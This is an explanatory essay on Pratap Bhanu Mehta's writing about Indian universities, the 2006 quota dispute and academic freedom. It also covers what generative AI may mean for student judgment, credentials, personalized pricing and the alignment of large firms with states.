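# Pratap Bhanu Mehta on generative AI, knowledge, education and human judgment

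## Who is Pratap Bhanu Mehta, and what does he think universities are for?

Pratap Bhanu Mehta (born 1967) is an Indian political theorist and a columnist for The Indian Express. He studied at Oxford and then at Princeton, where he wrote his doctorate on the moral and political philosophy of Adam Smith. He later headed the Centre for Policy Research, a think tank in New Delhi, and sat on the National Knowledge Commission, which advised India's prime minister on education and research. From 2017 to 2019 he was vice-chancellor (in effect, chief executive) of Ashoka University, a private liberal arts university outside Delhi. He has quarrelled in public with governments led by both of India's main parties.

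Mehta's subjects now include generative AI, software that learns from large bodies of text, images or code and produces new text, images or code on request. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In a column of 21 February 2026, Mehta discussed what AI means for states, markets and capital. He has been thinking about universities for much longer, mostly those in India, where he says degrees had stopped meaning much long before generative AI.

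### Private colleges, regulators and the worth of a degree

Mehta did most of his research on universities with Devesh Kapur, a political scientist then at Harvard. Kapur and Mehta (2004) began *Indian Higher Education Reform* by noting that politicians were denouncing the privatization of higher education while private colleges took over professional training. They counted seats across 19 states and found that private colleges held 15 percent of engineering seats in 1960 and 86.4 percent in 2003. In medicine, the private share rose from 6.8 to 40.9 percent.

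In their account, nobody had decided on this. Public colleges decayed, families with money left them, and state governments that had run out of funds let private colleges open. The new colleges also gave politicians more favors to hand out. The result was the "half-baked capitalism" of the paper's subtitle. Private colleges still needed official permission for much of what they did, and they taught much the same syllabus as public ones because a state university usually awarded their degrees. Public universities could not raise their fees or freely take private money, so families had no way to spend their savings on a better public university at home, though they could spend them on one abroad.

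Kapur and Mehta expected the state to remain the main provider of arts and science education, which enrolled about two-thirds of students but held little interest for private investors. They did not conclude that India should leave education to the market, and they disputed the finance ministry's view that subsidies go mostly to the well-off. Indian universities had more than eight men for every woman in the 1950s, but about three men for every two women by the late 1980s. They found that change hard to imagine without cheap places at public institutions, since parents pay more readily for sons than for daughters.

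Universities also issue credentials, degrees or certificates that others take as evidence of learning, whether or not the holder has learned anything. Kapur and Mehta thought most Indian degrees no longer served even this purpose, and they described the consequences as a vicious circle. If employers learn nothing from a degree, students have little reason to take their courses seriously, and nobody presses the colleges to teach better. Students put their effort into whatever does sort people, mainly entrance examinations, and into the private coaching classes that prepare for them. Those who can afford it go abroad. The colleges get worse, and employers learn even less from their degrees.

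Their best evidence is a rule of the University Grants Commission, the national regulator, that someone with a PhD must pass a further test before teaching at a public university, because the PhD alone doesn't prove ability. Beyond that, they mostly appeal to what "most observers" agree on. They cite no survey of employers and no comparison of graduates' wages, and the coaching boom could also come from the shortage of places at the few good colleges. Their claim about degrees is plausible but much less well measured than the seat counts, which are solid.

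They added two more circles. In one, rules meant to keep education equal leave public colleges short of money, which pushes families into paying more elsewhere. In the other, officials keep extending their control, whatever the consequences. In 1999 the government decided that a cabinet committee had to approve every professor at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, the country's most prestigious medical college. When the government finally relented, the institute appointed more than 50 professors in one day.

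Three years later, *Mortgaging the Future?* (Kapur and Mehta 2007) repeated much of this for a system that had grown to 14 million students, and added an argument about what planners can know. People disagree about what good higher education is. No one can forecast the jobs that graduates will do either, so a planner who fits courses closely to the labor market may be like "a general fighting the last war". Yet a few officials in Delhi were deciding how many universities to build and of what kind. The government wanted thirty new central universities, and Kapur and Mehta asked where the number came from. Centralization on this scale, they wrote, "presupposes an omniscience that few decision makers can have". They wanted many bodies, including universities, to make these choices. Their reasoning is close to Friedrich Hayek's on dispersed knowledge, his term for facts about local circumstances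 that are spread among many people and that no single person or office holds. This link is an inference, since Hayek is not in their references.

Nursing was one of their examples. Demand for nurses had exploded, but permission to open a nursing college or add seats to one could take years, and India went on producing more doctors than nurses. Slow and corrupt permitting also selects the wrong founders, people who are good at handling officials and are often politicians themselves. *The Challenges of a Liberal University* (Mehta, 2020) cites a study that attributed close to 80 percent of private colleges to politicians or politically connected families. In 2007 Mehta and Kapur also called the ruin of public colleges a deliberate strategy, because students who give up on them become customers of the colleges that politicians control. Their evidence is largely press reports about crooked vice-chancellors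 and leaked exam papers, which document corruption well but are rather weak evidence that anyone ruined the colleges on purpose.

Kapur and Mehta wanted colleges to answer to students instead of inspectors. They wanted colleges to disclose what happens to their graduates, several accrediting agencies to compete, and a proper fraud law to cover operators who collect fees and disappear halfway through the course.

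The paper also contains an odd thought experiment in which India abolishes most of its failing universities, drops the degree as a formal requirement, and sets well-designed examinations for which people can study however they like. Employers already trusted tests of this kind, such as the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, the elite engineering colleges, which some 300,000 people sat and 5,500 passed. Kapur and Mehta found it hard to see how the scheme could be worse than the status quo, but they acknowledged that education would become more Darwinian and that the country would give up on the idea that a college can improve its average student. Thomas Manuel, who reviewed their later book for The Wire (2017), doubted that the scheme would be much better.

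The second drawback is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Elsewhere they call providing a minimal signal to the job market the "primary purpose" of a university, and if that were the only purpose, good exams would be enough. Their discomfort suggests that they wanted a university to do more than sort students, though they do not say so explicitly.

Kapur and Mehta returned to the subject in *Navigating the Labyrinth* (2017), a collection they edited. Manuel sums up its central problem as "a surfeit of regulation and a deficit of governance". Official bodies control everything down to the canteen but cannot guarantee a decent education. They also disagree on how many universities and colleges there are. The editors, using the regulator's report, give 666 universities and 39,671 colleges for March 2014; a government survey found 760 and 38,498 six months later. In one chapter, Kapur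 and Madhav Khosla fault the Supreme Court for insisting that colleges be non-profit when so many run as businesses. Varughese (2019), in *Book Review*, highlights the editors' warning that weak primary schooling harms universities, and a chapter on student loans, which grew more than 200-fold in under 15 years. Manuel's main complaint is fair, because the editors make a convincing case for deregulation but are much vaguer about how it would improve governance. That question has become more important as the system has grown to more than 37 million students.

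### The quota dispute of 2006

India's public universities set aside a share of their places for castes once treated as untouchable (officially called Scheduled Castes) and for indigenous communities (Scheduled Tribes). Indians call these quotas reservations. In 2006 the Congress-led government moved to extend them at central institutions to the Other Backward Classes (OBCs), a large and varied group of castes ranked between the Scheduled Castes and the upper castes. Mehta resigned from the Knowledge Commission that May and made public his letter to the prime minister, Manmohan Singh.

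In *'Tokenism More Than Social Justice'*, Mehta supported "radical forms of affirmative action". He wanted to keep the existing quotas for Scheduled Castes and Tribes until someone found a better method. But he thought that the OBCs, at least in north India, had not suffered comparable deprivation, and that a well-designed deprivation index could identify the people who needed help. He asked why every institution in a country the size of India should follow one admissions formula. He was appalled that a group of ministers should decide whom universities teach, and told Singh that the government was treating them as "playthings for politicians". He thought more good colleges and more scholarships would do far more for access. In an article that the blog Nanopolitan (2006) quoted at the time, he blamed regulation for the shortage of good colleges.

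The sociologist André Béteille also left the Commission, and his objection was harsher. In *'... Silence By Your Office ...'*, he told Singh that India could build centers of academic excellence or give in to the politics of caste identity, but not both. Mehta thought better-designed measures could serve both excellence and justice.

His most searching critic was a friend, the political scientist Yogendra Yadav, whose open reply appeared in Outlook's *'Fuel To The Fire'*. Yadav asked how many elite medical, engineering or management institutions had ever used their freedom to introduce serious affirmative action. The official commission for Scheduled Castes and Tribes had documented many of them evading quotas they were already required to meet. He wrote that radical steps toward social justice have more often than not come from the state. He also complained that the Knowledge Commission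 had rejected the quota without offering an alternative. Yadav and Satish Deshpande had their own scheme, which gave applicants points for disadvantage by caste and by other inequalities. *Meeting the challenge of Mandal II* (Deshpande and Yadav, 2006) presented it as a way to do justice to merit as well.

They wanted to close a wide gap. By their figures, reprinted in the journal Seminar, 25.3 percent of urban upper-caste Hindus over 20 had a degree, compared with 8.6 percent of Hindu OBCs. Opinion was split inside the Commission too. The economist Jayati Ghosh, another member, supported reservation and called it necessary in *Without Reservations* (Ghosh 2006).

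Mehta, in *'My letter Is Redeemed...'*, answered that India had to find a "modus vivendi" among values such as social justice, diversity and autonomy. That does not fully answer Yadav's question about the record. Mehta's own work makes the question harder for him, since he and Kapur had blamed the "opportunism and supine attitude" of trustees and administrators for the universities' loss of independence. It is unclear why such people would use more freedom to admit poorer students. The best answer he could give is that a uniform rule also restricts the few colleges that would try something better. Parliament passed the law anyway, with 49.5 percent of seats reserved across all the groups.

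### What a liberal university is for

Liberal education is broad study across the humanities, social sciences and sciences, meant to develop a person's ability to think and not only to train them for a job. Mehta set out his view of it in the 2020 chapter, after his time as vice-chancellor. He begins with Sir Ashutosh Mukherjee, the vice-chancellor of Calcutta University, who in 1918 defined a university as a body of teachers and students "banded together in the pursuit of learning". Mehta writes that most Indian universities of Mukherjee's day mainly certified students. In their papers, Mehta and Kapur criticized universities for certifying badly, but by the chapter's standard even a university that certified well would fall short.

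For Mehta, the deciding question is who gets to define what a university is. The state has defined most of India's state universities, deciding what they taught, who taught it and what they charged. A liberal university has to keep its distance from officials and from investors who want a return. He calls the pursuit of knowledge "for its own sake" the "conceit" of such a university, and asks what kind of organization and funding could support it.

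His curriculum has nine aims, and he admits that they conflict. Students need breadth, an "intellectual literacy" that lets them function in varied settings, but they also need depth in one discipline, which takes more and more courses. They should find their own intellectual identities and be free to cross between fields. He asks whether the common core should be a stock of knowledge or a set of "styles of thinking", but doesn't answer. The basic skills used to be languages, writing and logical reasoning; now they include programming and a good deal of mathematics. He wonders how far a university can teach values. He would like graduates to be as much at home in India's vernacular languages as in the English-speaking world. Writing about research, he says the enchantment of a university lies in its capacity to "snatch snippets of intellectual order from a chaotic and complex world".

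The chapter is more a list of aims and tensions than a defense of them. It contains no theory of judgment, in the sense of deciding a particular case that no rule settles and being answerable for the decision. Mehta comes closest with the phrase about styles of thinking, and with his and Kapur's complaint that the Indian system works against "general intellectual virtues". It is reasonable to infer from these that he is a defender of judgment, but it is still an inference.

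He also gives social inclusion more weight than his critics of 2006 might have expected. He writes that both justice and prudence require it, because a poor and unequal country will not tolerate universities that only reproduce privilege. Ashoka gave financial aid to over 60 percent of its students, but private universities like it still tended to miss the lower middle class, who were deterred by the advertised fees. Most of the poorest lost their chance at university while still at school.

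Mehta's hope for independence rested on what he calls collective philanthropy, in which many donors fund a university and no single owner controls it. This is the model at Ashoka, which he had led until the year before. He acknowledged that a proper research university would need at least $600 million in gifts, that it would still need permits from the state, and that it would depend on the government not pressuring its donors.

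### The Nehru Memorial and Ashoka

Mehta had already left one institution over its independence from government. In August 2016 he resigned from the executive committee of the Nehru Memorial Museum and Library in New Delhi, a leading center for research on modern Indian history. The Wire's *'Political Pressure' Bad for Academics* printed his resignation letter. A selection committee had ranked Shakti Sinha first for the post of director. Sinha was a civil servant who had been private secretary to a former prime minister from the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which was in power in 2016. Mehta objected that the head of such a place must command the respect of scholars. He added that the advertisement had opened the post to pure administrators without the executive committee's approval, and that its deadline left no time to seek out better candidates. He granted that the committee and the government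 were entitled to put academic considerations aside, but wrote, "I cannot be complicit in this marginalisation."

At Ashoka, the pressure came through the founders. Mehta had stayed on as a professor after his term as vice-chancellor, but he resigned in March 2021. In his resignation letter, which NDTV published, he wrote that a meeting with the founders had made it "abundantly clear" that the university might consider him a political liability. They saw his public writing in support of constitutional freedom and equal respect as a risk to Ashoka. The Quint's *My Writing Perceived as Risky for Ashoka* quotes his next line: "In the interests of the University, I resign."

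This is his account of the meeting, but colleagues found it credible. Arvind Subramanian, formerly the government's chief economic adviser, resigned two days after Mehta, citing a lack of space for academic freedom (The Week, *Clear that my association is a political liability*, 2021). About 90 faculty members publicly supported Mehta, according to The Wire.

Mehta resigned from Ashoka less than a year after his chapter on the liberal university warned about pressure on donors. Students boycotted classes and asked him to come back. In his reply, printed in LiveWire's *‘Dear Superheroes’*, he thanked them for seeing that the protest was about Ashoka's "institutional integrity" and not about two professors. He said he would not return because the circumstances behind his resignation would not change for the foreseeable future.

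## What does his view of education mean for students and teachers who use AI?

Searches of Mehta's columns, lectures and interviews since 2023 found nothing by him on AI and education, so any account of his position has to be inferred from his writing about universities. His February column, *As we contemplate possibilities of AI, it is wreaking enduring transformations* (2026), is about states and capital. The most likely place to find a statement is his April interview with the podcast Ideas of India (2026), which has chapters on institutions of higher learning and on professional identities as sources of moral meaning.

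### The labor of the intellect

The best basis for an inference is *The University and Its Discontents* (Mehta, 2026), a short essay he wrote after a September 2025 event held by Oxford's Bonavero Institute of Human Rights. Mehta says that universities do many things, including helping people move up in society, but that their main vocation is to train and exercise the intellect so that human beings understand themselves, society and nature more deeply. He also says that changes in the economy, in how people produce knowledge and in methods of inquiry are putting universities under immense pressure. AI would fit under all three, but he doesn't name it, and the rest of the essay is about politics.

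Mehta argues that the right thinks universities corrupt national values, while parts of the left think universities' ideals of reason and universality are a cover for privilege. Both critiques weaken the belief that disinterested inquiry can serve a common good. Opposition parties no longer bother to defend universities, and professors have hardly managed to defend themselves. Mehta puts some of the blame on how universities describe themselves. They present themselves as open to every view, but in practice they are a collection of disciplines, each with standards of evidence that exclude some claims as false or irrelevant. People who expected an open forum lose trust in them. To regain that trust, universities would have to show that they cultivate the intellect and need independence to do it.

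The weakest premise is Mehta's claim about the main vocation, which he asserts without argument. He gives readers who think universities exist to get people jobs no reason to change their minds.

Mehta calls inquiry a "maddening labour of the intellect", but he also leaves unclear whether the labor itself produces understanding or has only been a burden people had to bear to reach it so far. If it is only a burden, software that removes it helps students, but if the labor produces understanding, students who let a chatbot do it for them won't gain any. His talk of "exercise" suggests he believes the labor produces understanding, since nobody can exercise on another person's behalf, but one word is weak evidence for that reading.

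### An essay on Ambedkar

The India Forum's *The Crisis of Academic Formation in the Age of AI* explicitly makes the stronger claim that reorganizing what one already knows "cannot be outsourced". Its example is reading B.R. Ambedkar, the jurist who chaired the drafting of India's constitution and was born into a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable. According to the article, reading him seriously requires this reorganization, which is slow and unpleasant.

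Suppose a teacher asks undergraduates to read Ambedkar's *Annihilation of Caste* (1936) and say whether he wanted to reform Hinduism or leave it. The text supports both readings, and there is no rule for how much weight to give each passage. Ambedkar tells Hindu reformers that caste will last as long as people believe in the scriptures that sanction it, and he announces that he is leaving the religion. Yet he also proposes a plan for reforming it, with one standard scripture and priests who have to pass an examination.

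An essay on this question can show the teacher what the student knows, earn marks toward a credential, and make the student exercise judgment. When a student reads the book and writes the essay alone, the essay does all three, well or badly.

A student who gives the question to a chatbot and hands in the answer still earns the marks if nobody notices. Current models would probably find both passages and write a competent essay about them. But the teacher learns nothing about what the student knows, and the student has judged only that the essay looked good enough to submit. If the teacher asks why the farewell to Hinduism should count for more than the plan to reform it, the student has to defend a decision they didn't make.

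The credential might not keep its value for long either. Kapur and Mehta described a vicious circle of empty degrees and idle students, and essays that anyone can generate would speed it up. By their account, degrees from most Indian colleges already have little value. The damage would be greater at the few good colleges, such as Ashoka, whose degrees still help employers judge graduates.

A student could also use the chatbot in a better way, by reading the book, drafting a view, asking for the strongest case against it, and then rewriting. That student has exercised judgment, perhaps more than one who worked alone and never met an objection. But the teacher may not be able to tell this essay from one the chatbot generated, so the essay often can't show that the student exercised judgment.

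Subhashis Banerjee (2026), a computer scientist at Ashoka, argues in his Indian Express column *AI is not killing education* that AI exposes how much of what universities measure and reward was never central to education. He thinks the usual alarm about plagiarism and declining effort misses the point. Mehta would probably agree about much Indian coursework, given how badly he thinks the system certifies students. But coursework can still teach students even if it is a poor measure of their ability. An employer may learn almost nothing about a student from ten essays on Ambedkar, though writing them may teach the student to follow a difficult argument. If a university drops essays because they no longer measure anything, its students will lose that practice too.

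Ashoka University has run an experiment close to this example. *AI in Academic Writing and Critical Thinking* describes a year-long project in which students wrote short argumentative essays in six disciplines, with and without AI. The university's writing center, which ran the project with Mphasis Lab, wanted to know how AI enters into the reasoning and the construction of context, rather than whether it improves academic writing in general. That is the right question, but comparing essays can only show what is on the page. To find out what the students had learned, someone would have to question them afterwards, without the software.

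### What teachers can do about it

Most Indian universities forbid generative AI in assignments, but students use it anyway. Mohan (2025), in *Indian colleges alarmed by AI misuse*, describes a professor in Bengaluru who congratulated a student on a performance and received a thank-you note drafted by a chatbot, which still included the sentence introducing it as a suggestion. Teachers have responded to students' use of AI with oral quizzes and handwritten exams.

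Handwritten and oral exams both give teachers some evidence again of what a student knows. Handwritten exams are worse at testing judgment, because students can memorize prepared answers, often with a coach's help. In an oral exam the teacher can keep asking why, but teachers of large classes don't have time to do that with each student, and marks from different conversations are hard to compare. Mehta raised a similar problem in 2020 when he asked whether letting students take diverse paths through a degree gets in the way of its "signalling function".

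In 2007, Kapur and Mehta proposed a thought experiment in which people could study however they liked for public examinations. The idea looks more practical now that a chatbot can serve as a cheap tutor. Supervised exams would protect the credential but do much less for students' judgment.

Bans on AI also affect students unequally. According to Times Higher Education's *In India, AI is only exacerbating academic inequality*, students unfamiliar with the digital world often don't know that AI tends to invent references, and some admitted they had no idea it could be wrong. More experienced students know how to avoid getting caught. If so, the rules will mostly catch the least prepared students. That ought to worry Mehta, who holds that a university's legitimacy depends on including such people. But a student too intimidated to ask a professor what a term means can ask a chatbot, which helps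 most where students have nobody else to ask.

### Testing whether the labor matters

An experiment could help settle whether the labor produces the understanding. Suppose a university gives two randomly chosen groups of students the same AI tutor. In one group the tutor gives answers, and in the other it only asks questions and points out mistakes. Both groups then take the same test without software. If the labor matters, the second group should do better on the test, even if the first group handed in better work during the course.

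Comparing students who have a tutor with students who don't would be a much poorer test, because someone who believes that learning requires labor could explain either result. They could say that the tutor made students work if it helped them, or did the work for them if it harmed them.

Even the better experiment would mostly measure what students know. A student could do well on the test yet be no better at deciding what Ambedkar meant. To test judgment, the examiners would have to set a text that neither group had seen, ask what its author was arguing, and press each student for reasons.

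### Expertise and research

Expertise is the knowledge and skill, built through practice, to do a task and judge whether it was done well. Students have traditionally acquired it by doing many tasks that an expert could have done faster. If AI now does those tasks, it isn't obvious how students will become experts.

In a 2020 chapter, Mehta wrote that a university's enchantment lies in producing knowledge, not in passing it on. He does not argue there or in his 2026 essay that AI threatens teaching but not research, on the grounds that machines only recombine what people already know. That would be a bad defense of research. A lot of human mathematics also combines known ideas in new ways, and nobody thinks less of it for that. The defense would also fail as soon as a machine found something new.

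His 2026 wording is easier to defend because it is about people coming to understand things, whoever finds them first. Suppose an AI system proves a theorem and a proof-checking program verifies every step. Mathematicians would not need to study the proof to find out whether the theorem was true, but they could still study it to understand why. Mehta thinks universities exist for that kind of study, and the AI system would have given mathematicians more of it to do.

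It is unclear whether anyone would pay for work that pursues understanding for its own sake. Mehta observes that many people in the private sector already think university protocols slow science down. A government or company that mainly wants results will find that complaint more convincing when machines produce the results, and he offers no reply that would satisfy someone who doesn't value understanding for its own sake.

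In a classroom it is easier to insist on understanding. A teacher could let students use whatever they like for the Ambedkar essay and then have them explain the result. That would fit Mehta's view well, because students would have to understand the material but could choose how to learn it. In a large class, students could record their explanations on video, but this is a weaker test than a conversation because nobody can interrupt with a question and the student can rehearse a script that a chatbot wrote.

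Indian universities often reward output over understanding. The India Forum essay attributes their rapid and uncritical adoption of AI to the metrics that now govern research and the pressure on doctoral students to produce. Mehta says the public thinks universities suffer from too little accountability, not too little freedom. Counting papers is an easy way to hold universities accountable, but it becomes nearly useless once a student can generate a paper without understanding it.

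### Other defenses of the liberal arts

Somak Raychaudhury, the vice-chancellor of Ashoka, is more optimistic than Mehta about what a liberal education can achieve. His *Shaping India’s Liberal Arts Education for the AI age* argues that the liberal arts form an "ethical imagination" and train citizens and leaders who will deploy AI responsibly. A liberal arts student might ask whose data went into an algorithm and what biases it carries, while others learn only how it works. These are good questions, but a chatbot will also raise them if asked, and showing that studying philosophy or history makes people deploy software more responsibly would require evidence about graduates. Mehta has been more doubtful about whether universities can teach values at all. His own case does not require graduates to be better than machines at anything, which makes it harder to refute but probably less persuasive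 to parents who pay the fees.

Times Higher Education's *Will AI be the death of liberal arts in Asia?* is gloomier. It predicts that merging human and artificial thinking will diminish the freedom of thought on which a liberal education rests, and it defends discussing views from across the political spectrum. Mehta also opposes excluding scholars for inconvenient politics, so long as their views do not compromise their teaching or research. But he thinks universities harm themselves when they promise boundless diversity. This difference matters more when students have chatbots that can list a dozen readings of Ambedkar in seconds. On Mehta's account, a liberal education requires more than exposure to many views, and students still have to learn a discipline's standards well enough to say which of those readings the text supports.

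## What does he say AI does to knowledge in markets and government?

In his column of 21 February 2026, Mehta looks at how AI is changing relations between states and big business. Part of his argument concerns dispersed knowledge, such as what people want and what they would pay for it. He starts by comparing two explanations of the backlash against globalization.

The first explanation is that factories closed, inequality rose, people feared for their culture, and governments did too little for those who lost out. On this account, the remedy would be a better welfare state. The second, which takes up most of the column, is that big business lost interest in open markets. Manufacturers gained from spreading production over many countries and could threaten to leave any country whose workers or government asked too much. AI instead gives large firms and governments reasons to work together.

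Mehta calls the second theory "more conspiratorial" and says it "certainly overstates the coherence of the transformation". He leaves open which theory will last. But in his closing sentence he treats AI as having already changed relations between states and capital, so he seems to believe much of the second theory. He also thinks the two theories are probably competitors, although both could easily be true. Lost jobs could explain why people voted against globalization, and AI could explain why large firms didn't defend it.

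The timing is a problem for the second theory. Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. AI can hardly explain how the backlash began, though it may help explain why it has lasted.

### Hayek and the price of tin

In two short sentences, Mehta claims that "price was information" in a Hayekian world but "information becomes price" in an AI-driven one. He doesn't explain the first half, which comes from a dispute about socialism. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could have that information. Much of the knowledge that matters in business is local and short-lived, such as which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics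 can't convey it to a central office, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place and quality.

Local knowledge isn't enough either, since each person's best decision depends on what is happening elsewhere. Hayek thought prices solved this problem. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed somewhere in the world or someone has found a new use for it, and the price goes up. People who use tin don't need to know which happened, only that they should use less. Some switch to substitutes, which also become more expensive, and suppliers look for more of everything affected. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage. This works only if tin has roughly the same price everywhere, apart from the cost of transport.

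### What a personalized price tells an outsider

Suppose a good costs 40 to make and two people each want one. The first would pay up to 100 and the second up to 60. If the only seller has to charge everyone the same, a price of 60 brings two sales and a profit of 40, while a price of 100 brings one sale and a profit of 60. The seller charges 100, and the second buyer goes without.

If the seller has enough data to predict what each person would pay, it can charge the first buyer 100 and the second 60, sell to both, and make 80. The second buyer gets the good and the first is no worse off, so many economists would call this an improvement. But the seller keeps all the gain, because both buyers pay exactly what the good is worth to them. At a single price of 60, the seller would also have sold to both buyers, and the first would have been 40 better off.

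Outsiders learn less from personalized prices than from posted ones. Anyone who sees a posted price of 100 knows they can buy the good for 100, and a rival who could make it for 70 knows there is money to be made. Someone who sees a receipt for 60 learns roughly what one stranger was willing to pay. They don't learn what the seller would charge them, and only the seller knows the whole pattern of demand.

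Suppose a tin shortage like Hayek's raises the cost of making the good from 40 to 70. If many sellers compete and charge close to cost, the price rises from about 40 to about 70, and everyone who uses the good or makes a substitute can see it. With personalized prices, the seller stops selling to the second buyer and keeps charging the first 100. The good still goes to the person who values it most, but the only price anyone pays has not changed, so an outsider watching it would not know there was a shortage. This is probably what Mehta means when he says markets become "systems of computational allocation".

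However, a lone seller with one posted price would also have charged 100 before and after the shortage, so much of the damage in this example comes from the lack of competition, not from AI. Competition would also undo the personalized prices, since a rival could offer the first buyer the good for 90. Resale would too, because the second buyer could buy at 60 and sell to the first at 80. Mehta's claim is strongest for sellers with few rivals, and he thinks AI produces such sellers. He compares Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google to the infrastructure monopolies of the early 20th century.

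He offers no evidence that personalized pricing is common. He writes that algorithmic systems "can generate" it, and names no firm that does it. Ordinary price changes are easy to mistake for it. An air fare may change by the hour, but if everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same fare, they can still judge from it how scarce the seats are. To show that prices are personal, researchers would have to compare what different people pay for the same thing at the same time, and count the discounts that shops send only to some customers. Without such figures, "information becomes price" is better read as a description of what firms could do.

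The idea is also older than the current models. In New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, Evgeny Morozov discusses a pro-capitalist book that had predicted data would replace prices as the economy's main organizing principle. Mehta adds the part about government.

### From prices to surveillance

Firms that set prices and target customers by algorithm need legal permission, access to data, and favorable national rules. Governments can grant all three, and they want to know what their citizens are doing. In Mehta's words, "Capital extracts data; the state gains surveillance capacity." The systems that serve consumers converge with those that watch citizens, and a few systems could take over decisions that many buyers, sellers and officials used to make separately. He concludes that big capital "is happy to align with authoritarianism".

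The first part of this argument is convincing. A record of where people go and what they buy helps a shop guess what they will pay, and it would also help the police follow them. This holds even without personalized pricing, because firms collect much the same data to target advertisements. But firms won't necessarily hand the data over, since they may fear losing customers and courts may forbid it. Mehta introduces the exchange as a possibility but later in the column writes as if it were already happening.

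There is some evidence for his view. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, reported that technology companies were retreating from transparency standards and increasingly complying with overly broad government requests to take down content. This shows that firms help governments censor, but not that they share customers' data, and a company can delete a post without using AI.

Mehta has two other reasons for expecting firms and states to align. Advanced AI needs data centers, chip factories and power supplies, which a firm can't move once it has built them, so its threat to leave a country is less credible. Governments also now compete to control technology, including chips, rare earths and cloud computing, rather than for access to markets, as they used to. He finds the alignment clearest in China but also sees it in American export controls and chip subsidies. For India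 and much of Europe, he thinks the question is whether domestic firms and the state can combine on a large enough scale to compete. His argument about exit is weak in one respect, because a firm can still choose where to put a data center before it builds. A government that wants the investment has to bargain with that firm much as it once did with manufacturers.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, point to democracies that are instead resisting the concentration of wealth and power with antitrust rules, human rights protections, and public alternatives to corporate AI. Mehta says global competition is no longer between light and heavy regulation, which leaves little room for such measures. But rules about who may combine or share data would directly affect the exchange he fears.

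### Can algorithms collect local knowledge?

Hayek's objection to statistics has lost some of its force. A retailer can now record each sale, so it no longer has to lump them together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can also use recordings of skilled workers to learn know-how that people have never put into words, and can find patterns that no person would notice. A shopkeeper used to know better than a distant executive which customer always wanted peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from its tills.

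Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to study the neighborhood's tastes, because she could go on profiting from what she learned if she fell out with headquarters. If nobody can transfer her knowledge, the model favors local ownership, as Hayek would have expected. If software can transfer it, central ownership is certain to do better once

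λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters runs the cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value that she could realize alone. If α were one fifth, λ would have to exceed 1.6, meaning that coordination would have to raise the productivity of her effort by more than 60 percent.

A second version of the condition includes how many cafés headquarters can keep track of. With 100 cafés and the same α, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can keep track of half of them, but only about 1.2 if it can keep track of them all. AI that processes more information therefore favors central control even if it provides no new information about any café.

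The model assumes that AI can transfer local knowledge, so it isn't evidence that AI does. The evidence offered is mostly about older technology. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to bake, call in more staff and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. That rise fits the argument, but it could have other causes. A chain that runs its shops centrally also still faces prices set by suppliers and rivals.

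Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may do badly in rare situations and with unusual tastes, though they expect these gaps to shrink. A more lasting difficulty is that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Human Progress' *AI Can’t Replace Free Markets* says that markets "generate new information" as well as coordinating what people already know. Someone may not know what they would pay for a new kind of product until they see it in a shop. Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* similarly argues that the difficulty is cognitive, though it looks computational, because much of the knowledge is private and subjective.

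People also change their behavior when they know someone is using their data against them. In the pricing example, the first buyer could learn to shop like the second. If the seller then charges both 60, it makes only 40, less than it made with a single price of 100. A seller that can't reliably tell its customers apart does better to post one price. Better software might still tell them apart, but buyers can also use software to disguise their behavior.

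These objections weaken the case for central planning more than they weaken Mehta's. A planner has to know a great deal to run an economy well, but a government can intimidate its critics while knowing much less. One defense of Hayek also helps Mehta. The economist Daron Acemoglu asked whether AI and supercomputers could overcome Hayek's concerns, and Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) answered that a key part of Hayek's argument does not depend on computing power. Markets let people decide well while knowing very little, because prices give them enough information. If prices become personal and no longer do this, buyers are worse off however much information the seller's computers hold.

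### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without permission. If such models are good enough, a few large firms can't control access to AI. Bremmer (2025), who heads the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thought the momentum lay with closed models that centralize power. A year later, BasisPoint Insight reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were arguing for open ones. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones.

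Open models weaken Mehta's theory less than one might expect. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and China is his clearest case of a state and its firms acting together. Running a model for millions of people still takes chips and electricity, and a small shop that downloads one doesn't get Amazon's records of what customers buy. Open models make states and firms less dependent on each other, but they don't protect anyone from surveillance, because a government could run one on its own records and watch its citizens without help from any AI company.

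### Adam Smith, two weeks later

None of the headlines on Mehta's columns from late February to mid-April 2026 mentions AI, and the column closest in subject to his February theory doesn't revise it. In *Revisiting ‘The Wealth of Nations’ and its abiding suspicion of concentrated power*, Mehta (2026) marks the 250th anniversary of Adam Smith's book and reads Smith's attack on mercantilism, the policy of protecting home producers from foreign competition, as an account of how private interests capture states. For Smith, free trade was a way to discipline concentrated economic power, and the February theory describes a world in which that discipline is failing.

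The Smith column also suggests a better objection to personalized prices than the one Mehta takes from Hayek, though he doesn't draw the connection himself. He says that market exchange, at its best, lets people deal with one another as equals, each appealing to the other's interest, and that this is hard to imagine without a fairly equal spread of wealth. A seller who knows the most each customer would pay, and who has no serious rival, isn't dealing with customers as equals. This objection would hold even if the algorithms allocated goods perfectly and the state never saw the data.
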